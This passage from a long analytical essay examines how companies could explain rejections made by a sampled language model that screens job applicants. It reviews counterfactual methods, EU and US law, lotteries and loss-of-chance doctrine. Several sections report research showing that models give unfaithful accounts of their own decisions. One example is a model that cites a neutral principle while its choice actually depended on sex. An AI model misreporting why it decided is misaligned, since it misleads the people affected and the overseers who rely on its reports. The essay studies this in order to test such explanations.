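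A ranking can still narrow the search for a change. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores tokens using the model's own probabilities. It reports that altering tokens in a prompt could produce a desired response, although only seven prompts were tested. The company could score the sentences in the applicant's file, choose the most influential and test realistic changes to them. Scoring several sampled assessments would be safer, because scoring only the one she received would have led the company to the employment gap rather than the four-month job.

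*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) skips the ranking and searches for a change directly. Its method, also from IBM, replaces words or short phrases in the prompt, using another model to fill the blanks, and runs the original model on each new version. It looks for a small edit that makes the new response differ enough from the old one. The user decides what counts as different, such as a new response that contradicts the old one or is less helpful. In one case, a model asked about the worst part of its job gave an informative answer only when the question was changed to ask about the most important part.

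On 500 prompts about moral questions, with two Llama models, CELL found an edit that led to a contradictory response in 58% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the length of the phrases it replaced. It found an edit that led to a less helpful response in 88% to 95% of cases. The edits changed 16% to 32% of the words on average.

These explanations have the form of counterfactuals, but the success rates include changes in the response that happened by chance. CELL does not subtract cases in which rerunning the unchanged prompt would also have produced a contradictory response. A chance success becomes more likely as the search tries more edits. If 5% of responses contradicted the original by chance, 50 edits would produce at least one contradiction 92% of the time.

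Luss and colleagues also varied the temperature. The share of CELL's edits that led to a contradiction rose from 75% at a temperature of 0.25 to 85% at 1.25, while the share for a method that made only one attempt per prompt stayed between 12% and 15%. One would expect this pattern if CELL's longer search succeeded partly by luck, but the pattern does not prove that it did.

The risk is much greater for the job applicant because her unchanged file gets through in 30% of runs. The company would therefore have to confirm any edit with fresh runs. It would also have to check that the edit makes sense for her, since a program that fills blanks with plausible words may turn one year of experience into ten.

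## Counterfactuals that the model states about itself

The easiest way for the company to get a counterfactual explanation is to prompt the model for one. After the model rejects the applicant, the company sends a follow-up message asking what would have changed the verdict, and the output might be that two more years of experience would have been enough. This takes one extra call and no search. But this output is more generated text, and a model can generate a plausible statement about its own decisions whether or not the statement is true.

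Anyone who can run the model can check such a claim by making the stated change to the file, giving the changed file to the model in a new conversation, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The conversation should be new because in the old one the model could read its earlier verdict and explanation, and might write something that agrees with them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports early checks of this kind, whose results depended heavily on the model and the task.

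### Whether the stated change reverses the decision

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) reports tests of seven open models on six collections of tasks. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly calculates that a care package weighs 16 pounds. The researchers ask it to revise the problem so that the model's answer becomes 25, and it raises the starting weight from two pounds to three. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answers 26 when given that problem in a new conversation.

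The researchers first used a simple request for a revision, at temperature zero. No model's revised maths problems produced the target answer more than 13% of the time. Results were better but uneven for yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to hiring. For hypothetical decisions such as whether to grant a loan, revisions reversed the decision 84% to 90% of the time for five models, but only 33% and 37% of the time for the other two. In a task about whether a person earned more than $50,000, the rate ranged from 6% to 100%, excluding one model that almost never produced a revision. Raising the temperature to 0.5 usually made little difference.

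The researchers also tried a two-step request, in which the model first identified the parts of the input that led to its answer and then changed only those parts. This raised one Mistral model's success rate on the maths problems from 0% to over 70%, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on the hypothetical decisions from 90% to 47%.

Models reached their target answers much more often when they could see the earlier conversation. With the simple request, the same Mistral model reached its target answer on the maths problems 86% of the time with the earlier conversation visible, but never in a new one. On the income task, Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 67% to 99%. If the company asks the model to confirm its explanation in the same conversation, the model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is true.

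### Changes that are too large or too small

A change that the model states can pass the test and still be of little use. It may well be true that an applicant would have got through with ten more years of experience and a doctorate, but that tells her almost nothing about what she lacked.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how far such statements overshoot. They used three prediction tasks with only two to four features each, so they could collect a model's prediction for every possible input and find the smallest change that would have reversed it. They defined the distance between two inputs as the average change per feature, as a fraction of that feature's range:

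d(z, z′) = (1/p) · Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features. The excess distance is the distance to the input the model stated minus the distance to the nearest input that reverses the prediction. An excess of 0.5 means the model overshot by half the span of the data.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. All ran at temperature zero except o3, which allows only a temperature of 1. They first asked the models for any change that would reverse the prediction, and then separately for the smallest one.

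| Task | Any change: reversals, average of seven models | Smallest change: reversals, average of seven models | o3's excess distance, any change | o3's excess distance, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The excess distances include only the changes that worked. When o3 could make any change to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house 46% of the time. When the models had to find the smallest change, they usually proposed one that was too small to work. In hiring, a model might suggest six more months of experience, which in the earlier example would lower the chance of rejection only from 70% to 60%.

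Mayne and colleagues tested whether random variation could explain the failures, since a model whose predictions vary has no sharp boundary to find. They gave 50 rewordings of the income task to Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1. Its predictions varied only within a narrow band, and 91.4% of the changes that had failed earlier also failed under all 50 rewordings. Repeating the main experiment at a temperature of 1 gave much the same results.

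A more likely cause is that the models do not try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model discussed what makes houses expensive but never whether its own answer would have been different. Explicitly instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. If the screening model works the same way, its statement to the applicant describes what employers generally want, which may not be what affected her verdict.

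### Predicting other outputs from an explanation

A model often gives a general reason, such as "limited experience", instead of an exact change that would alter the outcome. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed testing whether people can use such reasons to predict the model's outputs on altered inputs, a property it calls counterfactual simulatability. It found that explanations often misled people, and that plausible explanations were no more useful for prediction than implausible ones. So an applicant who finds her explanation convincing has little evidence that it is accurate.

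*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to free text. GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and answered medical questions, explaining each output. It then wrote new articles and questions to which the same explanation should apply, and responded to those. Student annotators inferred from the explanation what the new output should contain, then checked how much of it appeared. For news, the share was 81% when the model gave its explanation before the summary and 89% when it did so afterwards. For medical advice, the shares were 51% and 59%. In a larger test with three models, GPT-4 Turbo replaced the annotators, and the shares were 66% to 93% for news and 46% to 66% for medical advice.

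Medical advice is harder to predict because a small detail can change it. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it. Screening a job application is probably more like giving medical advice than summarising news. The medical figures are less reliable, though, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into their parts, and only 52 of its 90 altered questions were suitable for the test.

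The high figures for news also lack a comparison with people who saw no explanation, who could still guess that a summary will mention the main event. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured how well readers predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanation. Their system, CHIVE, uses one language model to look for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses, edit the prompt, and measure how much more or less common the behaviour becomes.

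In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Each such experiment produces a claim, with a known answer, that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the cases in between.

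Five models judged these claims, with and without an explanation from the model that had produced the behaviour. The explanations did not help, whether they came from a small model (Qwen3-8B) or a large one (Qwen3.5-397B). Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help either. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each tool. But CHIVE selects surprising behaviour, so models may explain ordinary decisions better.

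### Explanations that vary between requests

The model samples its explanation as well as its assessment, so a second request may produce a different reason. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (*Necessary or Sufficient?*, 2026) asked recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models to match clients with financial advisers and to name the three facts about the client that mattered most. When the models could describe the facts in their own words, their answers to repeated requests scored 0.929 on a measure of instability. When they had to choose from a fixed list of 18 names for such facts, the score fell to 0.235. Part of the fall must come from wording, since a model can express one reason in several ways, but the answers still varied somewhat when the models used the list.

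A model's explanation can also change with the phrasing of the request. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models whether two records described the same thing and compared their explanations under different prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreement between rankings of the reasons was often between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

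A stable explanation can still be wrong. Pawar and colleagues changed each fact about the client and ran the model three times to see how often it chose a different adviser. In 57.6% of cases, a fact the model had left out affected the choice more than at least one of the three facts it had named.

Suppose the screening model gives the applicant's experience as the reason in 60% of its answers and the wording of her summary in the other 40%. Two answers will then give different reasons 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A company that dislikes the first answer can ask again until it gets one it prefers, and the applicant will see only that one.

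The explanation also depends on which assessment the model wrote. If her assessment reads "Gap in employment. Reject.", the model will probably name the gap when the company asks what would have changed the verdict. But in the earlier example with three possible assessments, removing the gap left her chance of rejection at 70%. Another applicant with an identical file might have received "Changes jobs too often. Reject." and a different explanation.

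The model also cannot determine what the same random draw would have produced from a better file, because the program that runs the model generates the random numbers and does not pass them to the model. At best, the model can predict how a change to the file would affect the probability of rejection.

### A test with repeated runs

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation, because outputs and explanations both vary between runs. If the applicant succeeds once with a changed file, that may be luck, because even her unchanged file succeeds 30% of the time.

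Suppose half of the changes that the model names work as well as two more years of experience, and the other half do nothing. One successful run then raises the probability that a named change works from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%.

A sound test compares rejection rates for both files:

1. Ask for the explanation several times and keep every answer.
2. Turn each answer into an exact edit to the file, and decide how large an effect will count as a success.
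3. Run the original file and the edited one many times each, in new conversations that contain neither the first verdict nor the explanation, with the same model version and settings.
4. Compare the two rejection rates.

Suppose the company borrows CHIVE's 30 responses per prompt and requires rejection to fall by at least 30 percentage points.

| Stated change | Passes a single run | Passes the test with 30 runs per file |
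|---|---|---|
| Two more years of experience | 80% | 97% |
| Reworded summary | 40% | 7% |
| A change with no effect | 30% | 1% |

Under the same half-and-half assumption as before, a change that passes the longer test has about a 99% chance of working. At the prices mentioned earlier, the 60 runs would cost about 5 cents with GPT-6 Luna or 60 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol. A threshold of 30 points suits only large effects, and smaller effects need far more runs.

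If the company used only this test, a model could pass by exaggerating the change needed, since a change as large as ten more years of experience would pass easily. The company should therefore also test smaller versions of any change that passes. It should compare the effect with that of harmless rewordings, for the reasons given earlier.

Once the company has these results, it no longer needs to trust the model's account of itself. It has used the account only to decide what to test, and another model could also have suggested that. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used a tool to find the cause of a model's odd behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the first three guesses included the cause in at least 60% of attempts. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $2, excluding the cost of running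 the model under study. That is at least 200 times the price of one extra request to the screening model, but the company can test a single stated change for 60 cents or less.

### Whether newer models describe themselves better

The models that did so badly at finding the smallest change date from 2025 or earlier, and a defender of self-explanation can reply that newer ones know themselves better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the best evidence for this. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether an employee would soon leave a company. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. If a₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and a₁ their accuracy with it, the gain is

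(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%, because the explanation removes a fifth of the errors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

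This conflicts with the CHIVE results, in which models' own explanations did not help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, because explaining a yes-or-no answer about a short list of facts is easier than explaining odd behaviour in open-ended conversation. Job screening has elements of both tasks, since the verdict is simple but the file and the assessment are free text.

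Using a larger model or more reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. Among the commercial models that Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested, larger ones did not give clearly better explanations. Pawar and colleagues scored each fact in a client's profile by how often it led to the same choice of adviser when the rest of the profile was hidden. In 76% of its answers without reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out a fact that scored higher than one it had named. With the most reasoning, this fell to 40%, but the model did not consistently get better at ranking the facts it named.

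Training on real experiments looks more promising. After Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour, both judged new claims about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. But a further test with two small models found no sign of special self-knowledge. After training on the same data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Training the Qwen models to write full explanations worked less well. They produced confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong and made the strongest readers' predictions worse.

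Even the favourable study found that 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A job applicant who suspected sex discrimination could receive an explanation that cites a similarly neutral principle, and only rerunning the model with the applicant's sex changed would show that it was false.

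## Forms an adequate legal explanation could take

After the company finds out what affected the rejection, it still has to tell the applicant. Even an accurate explanation can be poor if she cannot understand it or use it to challenge the decision.

### Four tests

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not draw up a checklist in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but its reasoning supports four tests for a notice:

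- Procedure: the notice describes what the company actually did to reach the decision.
- Clarity: a person without technical training can understand it.
- Contest: it helps her to give her view of the decision and challenge it, which the Court treats as the main purpose of the right.
- Truth: its statements about her own case are true.

A notice can pass either the procedure test or the truth test and fail the other. If the company correctly explains that it acted on one sampled assessment but wrongly adds that her spelling counted against her, the notice fails the truth test. If the company correctly reports that her short experience made rejection likely but leaves out the sampling, the notice fails the procedure test.

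The judgment implies that an explanation must be accurate, because an inaccurate account cannot describe a procedure "actually applied". American credit law expressly requires the actual reasons.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) does something similar for the AI Act. It translates the Act's duties into three properties that engineers can score: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Faithfulness roughly matches the truth test, and complexity matches the clarity test. None of the three measures whether a person can use the explanation to contest a decision, so a method could score well on all of them and still give her no grounds for a challenge.

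### Five sample notices

Suppose the company ran the model once on the applicant's file, saved the random numbers, and later found that the model rejects her actual file 70% of the time and the same file with two more years of experience 20% of the time. The company could explain the decision to her in writing in at least five ways.

| Notice | Procedure | Clarity | Contest | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
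| Plain counterfactual | Fails | Passes | Partly passes | Fails |
| Same-draw counterfactual | Passes | Partly passes | Partly passes | Passes |
| Probabilities before and after a change | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes for the file, but leaves this run unexplained |
| Chance alone | Passes | Passes | Partly passes | Passes, but explains little |
| A reviewer's reasons | Depends on who really decided | Passes | Passes | Depends on who really decided |

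The plain counterfactual is the shortest:

> You would have passed our screening if you had had two more years of relevant experience.

Wachter and colleagues proposed this form of explanation. The applicant can use it to check whether the company recorded her experience correctly, but she cannot tell from it that chance played any part. It is also too strong for a decision based on a single run, because the model would still have rejected the better file one time in five.

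In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that counterfactual advice is useful only if the model is still the same when the person acts on it. They report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the decision-maker must keep even if it has since changed the model. Sampling makes that promise hard to keep even if the model stays the same. If 100 rejected applicants each gained two years of experience and reapplied, the model would reject about 20 of them again, and the company would have to override those rejections by hand.

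The company could use its log instead:

> Our software uses random numbers when it assesses applications, and we saved the ones it used for yours. With the same numbers and two more years of experience in your file, it would have advanced you.

An auditor can confirm this from the log, but the applicant cannot, and she may wonder why the same random numbers matter. The advice also depends on her luck. Suppose that, in the simplified program that draws a single number, two applicants with identical files draw 0.65 and 0.10. The company can truthfully tell the first that a reworded summary would have got her through, and the second that even two more years of experience would not have helped. The second applicant would reasonably but wrongly conclude that she was much further from the standard than the first.

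A statement of probabilities avoids this, because both applicants would receive the same letter:

> We ran our software once on your application, and it rejected you. It rejects your application about 70 times in 100. If you had two more years of relevant experience, it would reject you about 20 times in 100.

She learns that her experience mattered a great deal, so she can check how the company recorded it and whether it overlooked any. She also learns that her unchanged file is accepted about three times in ten, which she may want to raise with the company. The explanation needs the word "about" because the rate is an estimate. If the company ran her file 100 times and counted 70 rejections, the true rejection rate is probably between 61% and 79%. The company must also have tested the version of the model that rejected her.

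The company might think it more honest to mention only the random draw:

> Our software could have advanced or rejected your application. It produced one of these results at random, and we acted on it.

This explanation is accurate and easy to follow, but it contains nothing about her data, and the Court requires that she be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The company could also send the same letter to almost everyone it rejects, including a person whose file fails 99 times in 100. The explanation works better alongside the probabilities than in place of them.

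Mentioning chance may still be valuable. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations but argue that a good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes about each fact in it. An applicant who assumes that software always gives the same answer to the same question would learn a lot from the mention of chance, while an engineer who builds such systems would learn almost nothing.

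Finally, a person could make the decision and give the reasons:

> A recruiter read your application and rejected it. The job requires three years of relevant experience, and your application shows one. If this is wrong, please tell us and we will reconsider.

This gives her the most to argue with, because she can dispute the record, the relevance of an earlier job, or the way the recruiter applied the requirement. But the notice is true only if the recruiter decided on that ground. Suppose the recruiter sees the model's verdict first, and rejects 90% of files like hers when the model has rejected them but only 30% when it has advanced them. The random draw still changes her chance of rejection by 60 percentage points, which the three-year requirement does not explain. To avoid this, the recruiter should apply the criteria before seeing the model's verdict, or never see it.

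*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) describes the view that people's accounts of their own decisions are also selective and sometimes composed after the fact, so language models may not be uniquely at fault. That is a reason to check the recruiter's stated reason as well. If the recruiter advanced other people with one year of experience, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

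When a human reviewer genuinely makes the decision, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply, so the applicant would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. The date when that article starts to apply is disputed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the view that its practical reach follows the postponed timetable for high-risk systems, so it would have little effect on hiring until December 2027. If that is correct, an applicant who gets the reviewer's notice, which is the most useful one, may for now have the weakest right to it under these two laws.

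### Whether chance explains the decision or discredits it

An explanation that reveals a weakness in a decision is useful because the right to an explanation exists mainly to help people contest decisions. For example, an applicant who learns that another run of the model might have accepted her may treat this as an admission. The company's lawyer could object that a statement cannot both explain a decision and discredit it, but a statement that does both helps her contest the decision.

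Telling an applicant that "another run might have accepted you" explains almost nothing unless it includes the probability of acceptance. With that probability, the explanation can separate the effect of her file, which made rejection likely, from that of the random draw, which decided the outcome in this run.

If she challenges the decision, she can use the variation between runs to show that neither her file nor the company's criteria settled the result. The variation does not show that the company should have accepted her, since most runs would have rejected her. How much it matters depends on how often the model accepts her file. If it did so once in 100 runs, the variation would resemble the occasional mistake in any large procedure. If it did so 30 times in 100, the company could hardly maintain that it had assessed her and found her unsuitable.

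The natural remedy is a new decision. When an official's procedure was flawed, courts often set the decision aside and send the case back without dictating the result. Rerunning the model for anyone who complains would reward persistence, because an applicant like her would have a 51% chance of getting through in at least one of the two runs (1 − 0.7²), compared with 30% for someone who never complains. If the company used an 11-run vote instead, her chance would fall to 8%, which is worse than under the defective procedure. The best remedy is a review by a person who has not seen the model's output, and the GDPR already gives her a right to human intervention in decisions covered by Article 22.

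### Undisclosed randomness and fair lotteries

The complaint that hidden randomness is arbitrary rests on the principle that decision-makers should treat like cases alike. If two people submit the same file as the applicant, the company gives them opposite results 42% of the time, and neither has done anything to deserve the difference. Concealing the randomness is a separate wrong, because a rejected applicant who believes the company weighed her merits may give up on that kind of work, when a second run might have got her an interview.

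Concealment also makes manipulation easy. Suppose the model rejects an applicant in 70% of runs, and a recruiter can secretly run it up to three times and keep whichever result they prefer. A recruiter who dislikes the applicant can obtain a rejection 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and one who likes her can reduce her chance of rejection to 34% (0.7³). Either could then show her a genuine assessment of her file by the model. Requiring the company to run the model only once and log the result would prevent this, provided someone checks the log.

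A defender of sampling can reply that lotteries are often fair. Schools with too many applicants draw lots for places, and the United States allots some immigrant visas by lottery. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that if several people have equal claims to something only one of them can have, a lottery partly honours each claim by giving everyone an equal chance. A properly run lottery also prevents favouritism. If applicants near the borderline are about equally good, there is a case for letting chance choose among them.

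This is a good defence of lotteries, but it doesn't work well for a sampled verdict because the model also applies chance to people with unequal claims. If a strong applicant's file gets through 90% of the time and the file in the running example gets through 30% of the time, the strong applicant will be rejected while the other advances in 3% of cases (0.1 × 0.3).

Nobody chose the model's odds as a measure of merit, even if one could call it a weighted lottery in which better files get better odds. An engineer might change the temperature to make the prose less repetitive, and this could also change her chance of getting through. If the model wrote only "reject" or "advance", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce her chance from 30% to about 16%, and raising it to 2 would increase it to about 40%.

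An employer that wants a lottery can hold one openly. Ties do occur, as they did at the cut-off in Ul Haq and colleagues' rankings. Suppose ten applicants meet the standard equally well and there are three interview places. The employer draws lots, and each has the same 30% chance that the sampled model gave the applicant in the running example. The employer could then write:

> Ten applicants met our standard equally well for three places, and we drew lots.

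That sentence passes all four tests. It describes the procedure, anyone can understand it, and a rejected candidate can ask how the employer established the tie or conducted the draw. In many legal systems a private employer may choose between candidates for any reason the law does not forbid, so drawing lots is probably lawful in itself. Public bodies generally have to justify their choices, so they would need a stronger justification for drawing lots.

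### Loss of chance

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has long dealt with claims about what would have happened. Under the usual "but for" test, the claimant must show that, more probably than not, she would have escaped the harm but for the defendant's wrong. She recovers in full if that probability is above 50%, and otherwise recovers nothing.

Some courts instead treat a lost chance as a loss in its own right. The best-known English example is *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a contract case whose facts resemble a job application. An actress reached the last 50 in a competition for 12 theatrical engagements, but the organiser did not give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the final selection. Nobody could know whether she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld her award of £100 for the lost chance.

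English judges have been much less willing to do this in medical cases. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury promptly. The trial judge found a 25% chance that proper treatment would have prevented his disability and awarded him a quarter of the full damages. The House of Lords reversed the award. It reasoned that the number of blood vessels still intact when he reached the hospital already determined whether the hip could be saved, and that probably too few had survived. Some American courts have allowed proportional damages. In *Matsuyama v Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court of Massachusetts allowed them for a patient's reduced chance of survival.

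These cases fit sampled decisions fairly well. Suppose the company's software had wrongly dropped two years of experience from the applicant's file, so that the model rejected it 70% of the time instead of 20%. Whatever sampler the company uses, there is at least a 71% probability that the correct file would have been accepted on the same draw, so she passes the "but for" test. If the software had garbled her summary instead, the probability would be between 14% and 57%, and a court could not say whether she passed the test without knowing how the sampler worked. It could still say that the error lowered her chance of acceptance by ten percentage points. If the company logged the draw, the case is more like *Hotson*, because there is then a fact to find out.

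Even the size of the award depends on whether the court considers only how much the error lowered an applicant's chances before the run, or also takes into account that she was rejected. Suppose the error about experience affects 100 applicants, and the model advances 30 of them instead of 80. Each applicant's chance of advancing falls by 50 percentage points, so the first approach gives each of the 70 rejected applicants half the value of a place. The company then pays for only 35 places, although the error eliminated 50. The second approach divides the value of those 50 places among the 70 rejected applicants, so each receives about 71% of the value of a place.

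Compensation for a lost chance, however, requires a wrong that took the chance away. The actress never got to compete, whereas an applicant whose file the company processed correctly had her 30% chance and was unlucky. Sampling alone therefore gives her no claim under the doctrine. The doctrine still supports a notice that gives probabilities, because it shows that courts can work with statements such as "the error reduced her chance from 80% to 30%".

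### Criticism of explanation duties

Much of the academic criticism of counterfactual explanations applies even when a system always gives the same result. Barocas and colleagues argue that these explanations depend on easily overlooked assumptions about the person's life. One is that the person can make the suggested change without changing anything else. If a lender advises a man to earn more, he may take a better-paid job and then be refused the loan because the move reset his length of employment. The applicant faces the same difficulty, since she might gain her two years by moving between short contracts, and a four-month job already counts against her.

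Barocas and colleagues also object that a counterfactual explanation gives the decision-maker a new power. For most decisions, many different changes would have reversed the result, and the company chooses which to mention. It might pick the change that is easiest for the person to make, or the one that hides the most embarrassing factor. A search for easy changes tends to pass over characteristics such as race, so it may leave someone believing the result was within her control. Barocas and colleagues contrast this with the principal reasons that American lenders must give, which work more like a justification and can reveal what counted against a person even if she cannot change it.

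Sampling gives the company more discretion over the explanation, because it can also choose whether to report one logged draw or a rate over many runs. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactual explanations instead of only the nearest. This helps, but the company still selects them, and Barocas and colleagues warn that disclosing enough of them could reveal the model, which firms will resist. A regulator could limit the company's discretion more directly by requiring the same kind of comparison for a fixed list of criteria, whether or not the results favor the company.

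In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of how lawyers view such explanations. They contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and conducted six interviews. The experts imagined they were in-house advisers to a bank whose software had refused a customer credit. They saw a chart of the factors that mattered most across all customers and two of three explanations of the individual decision.

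Those who saw a set of counterfactual examples thought, by a small majority, that it would help the customer contest the refusal, but not that it would let her check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One participant wrote that it "seems great to make a customer happy" but could not see how it would help her assess the risk of discrimination. Most participants found the explanations as a whole hard to understand, and several asked for plain text instead of charts.

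Only six people judged the counterfactual examples, so a small majority means very little. The bank's model also always returned the same score for the same customer, so the experts never had to consider chance. Their distinction is still useful to the applicant. A letter about two more years of experience may help her argue with the company, but it doesn't show whether the company treats women or older people worse. Someone has to compare many files to find that out.

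Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a more basic objection, using credit scoring as its example. It argues that technical explanations serve the engineers who build a system, and that giving them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" of compliance. Górski distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. People expect a judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to disclose which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert must still give reasons, and Górski argues that a bank that relies on a score should too. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) also links legal explanation to giving reasons, and finds that the explanations engineers produce for users struggle to meet that standard.

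This supports the reviewer's notice over the other four. But a sound justification can still conceal what happened. The applicant's file would equally support a letter rejecting her for her short experience or one advancing her for her relevant skills. If the company draws a verdict at random and then writes whichever letter fits, every letter will look well reasoned, yet some people with identical files will be rejected and others advanced. Górski suggests that language models might write justifications, with a set of logical rules to guard against false statements. Such rules could catch a letter that misstates her experience, but not one that gives a sound reason for a randomly drawn verdict. A duty to justify therefore works only if the reasons come before the decision and the company applies them to everyone.

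Other critics think the Court asked for too little technical detail. *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* argues that the judgment weakens people's ability to assess these systems independently, because it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome procedure for weighing trade secrets. *Explaining Credit Scores* similarly argues that an expert intermediary who has the formula could simplify it for consumers, audit it and help them sue, but can't do so if the company doesn't have to disclose it.

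This criticism is only partly right for a sampled decision. The seed and the model's settings would mean nothing to most applicants, but an expert would need them to check a same-draw counterfactual. The sensible arrangement is a short notice for the applicant and a full log for a regulator, a court or an expert bound to secrecy. The judgment's procedure for trade secrets already provides for part of this arrangement.

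Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) look beyond data protection and derive requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, including company directors' duties, product safety and liability. A notice that helps a job applicant may thus be useless to an engineer who must show that a product is safe.

Even a good individual notice may be the wrong tool. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people only the illusion of a remedy. They note that individual rights have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person, and they want more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on people's behalf. Random variation supports their argument, because an applicant with one letter cannot discover that the company's results vary. A regulator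 could discover it in a day by running 1,000 files 11 times each, for about $9 to $106 at the prices given earlier.

### Deciding without sampling

A stricter position is that a company should not make a decision by sampling if it cannot explain that decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 guidance already takes this position on complex lending algorithms. *Enabling contestation*, which concerns AI in the courts, offers a rationale. It treats the right to an explanation as both a procedural right and a substantive requirement that safeguards contestation "by design". On that view, the company has to choose a method it can explain before it rejects anyone.

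The rule would mainly affect companies that neither log their draws nor measure their rejection rates, because a company that does both can explain a sampled decision. It also would not answer the complaint that sampled decisions are arbitrary. An employer that draws a verdict at random and fully explains this has met its duty to explain, but the applicant can still object that it should have judged her on her merits.

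The rule would also have to cover only the decision. The company could let the wording of each assessment vary, as long as the decision did not depend on a single run. Taking a majority vote over 11 runs would achieve this cheaply, although the result would still vary for borderline files. Fixing the seed would technically comply with the rule but achieve little more, since changing a comma in the input could still change the decision.

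A better use of sampling is to find the cases that a recruiter should review. The company could run the model three times, follow a unanimous result and send every split to a recruiter. The applicant's file would reach a recruiter 63% of the time, but the model would still reject her unanimously 34% of the time. With 11 runs, 98% of files like hers would go to a recruiter, as would about 10% of files that the model rejects 99 times in 100.

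The main burden is therefore on recruiters' time. Of the 191 deliberately borderline applications that Gao and Jiang ran three times, up to 28 had mixed results. At 15 minutes each, those would take a recruiter seven hours, and an ordinary pool should contain fewer mixed results.

Some applicants would also be worse off. If ten employers use the same model and all decide by an 11-run vote, the applicant's chance of passing at least one screening is about 56%, down from 97% with single runs. Employers who want to preserve such chances can openly send borderline files to different reviewers or draw lots among the applicants they cannot separate.
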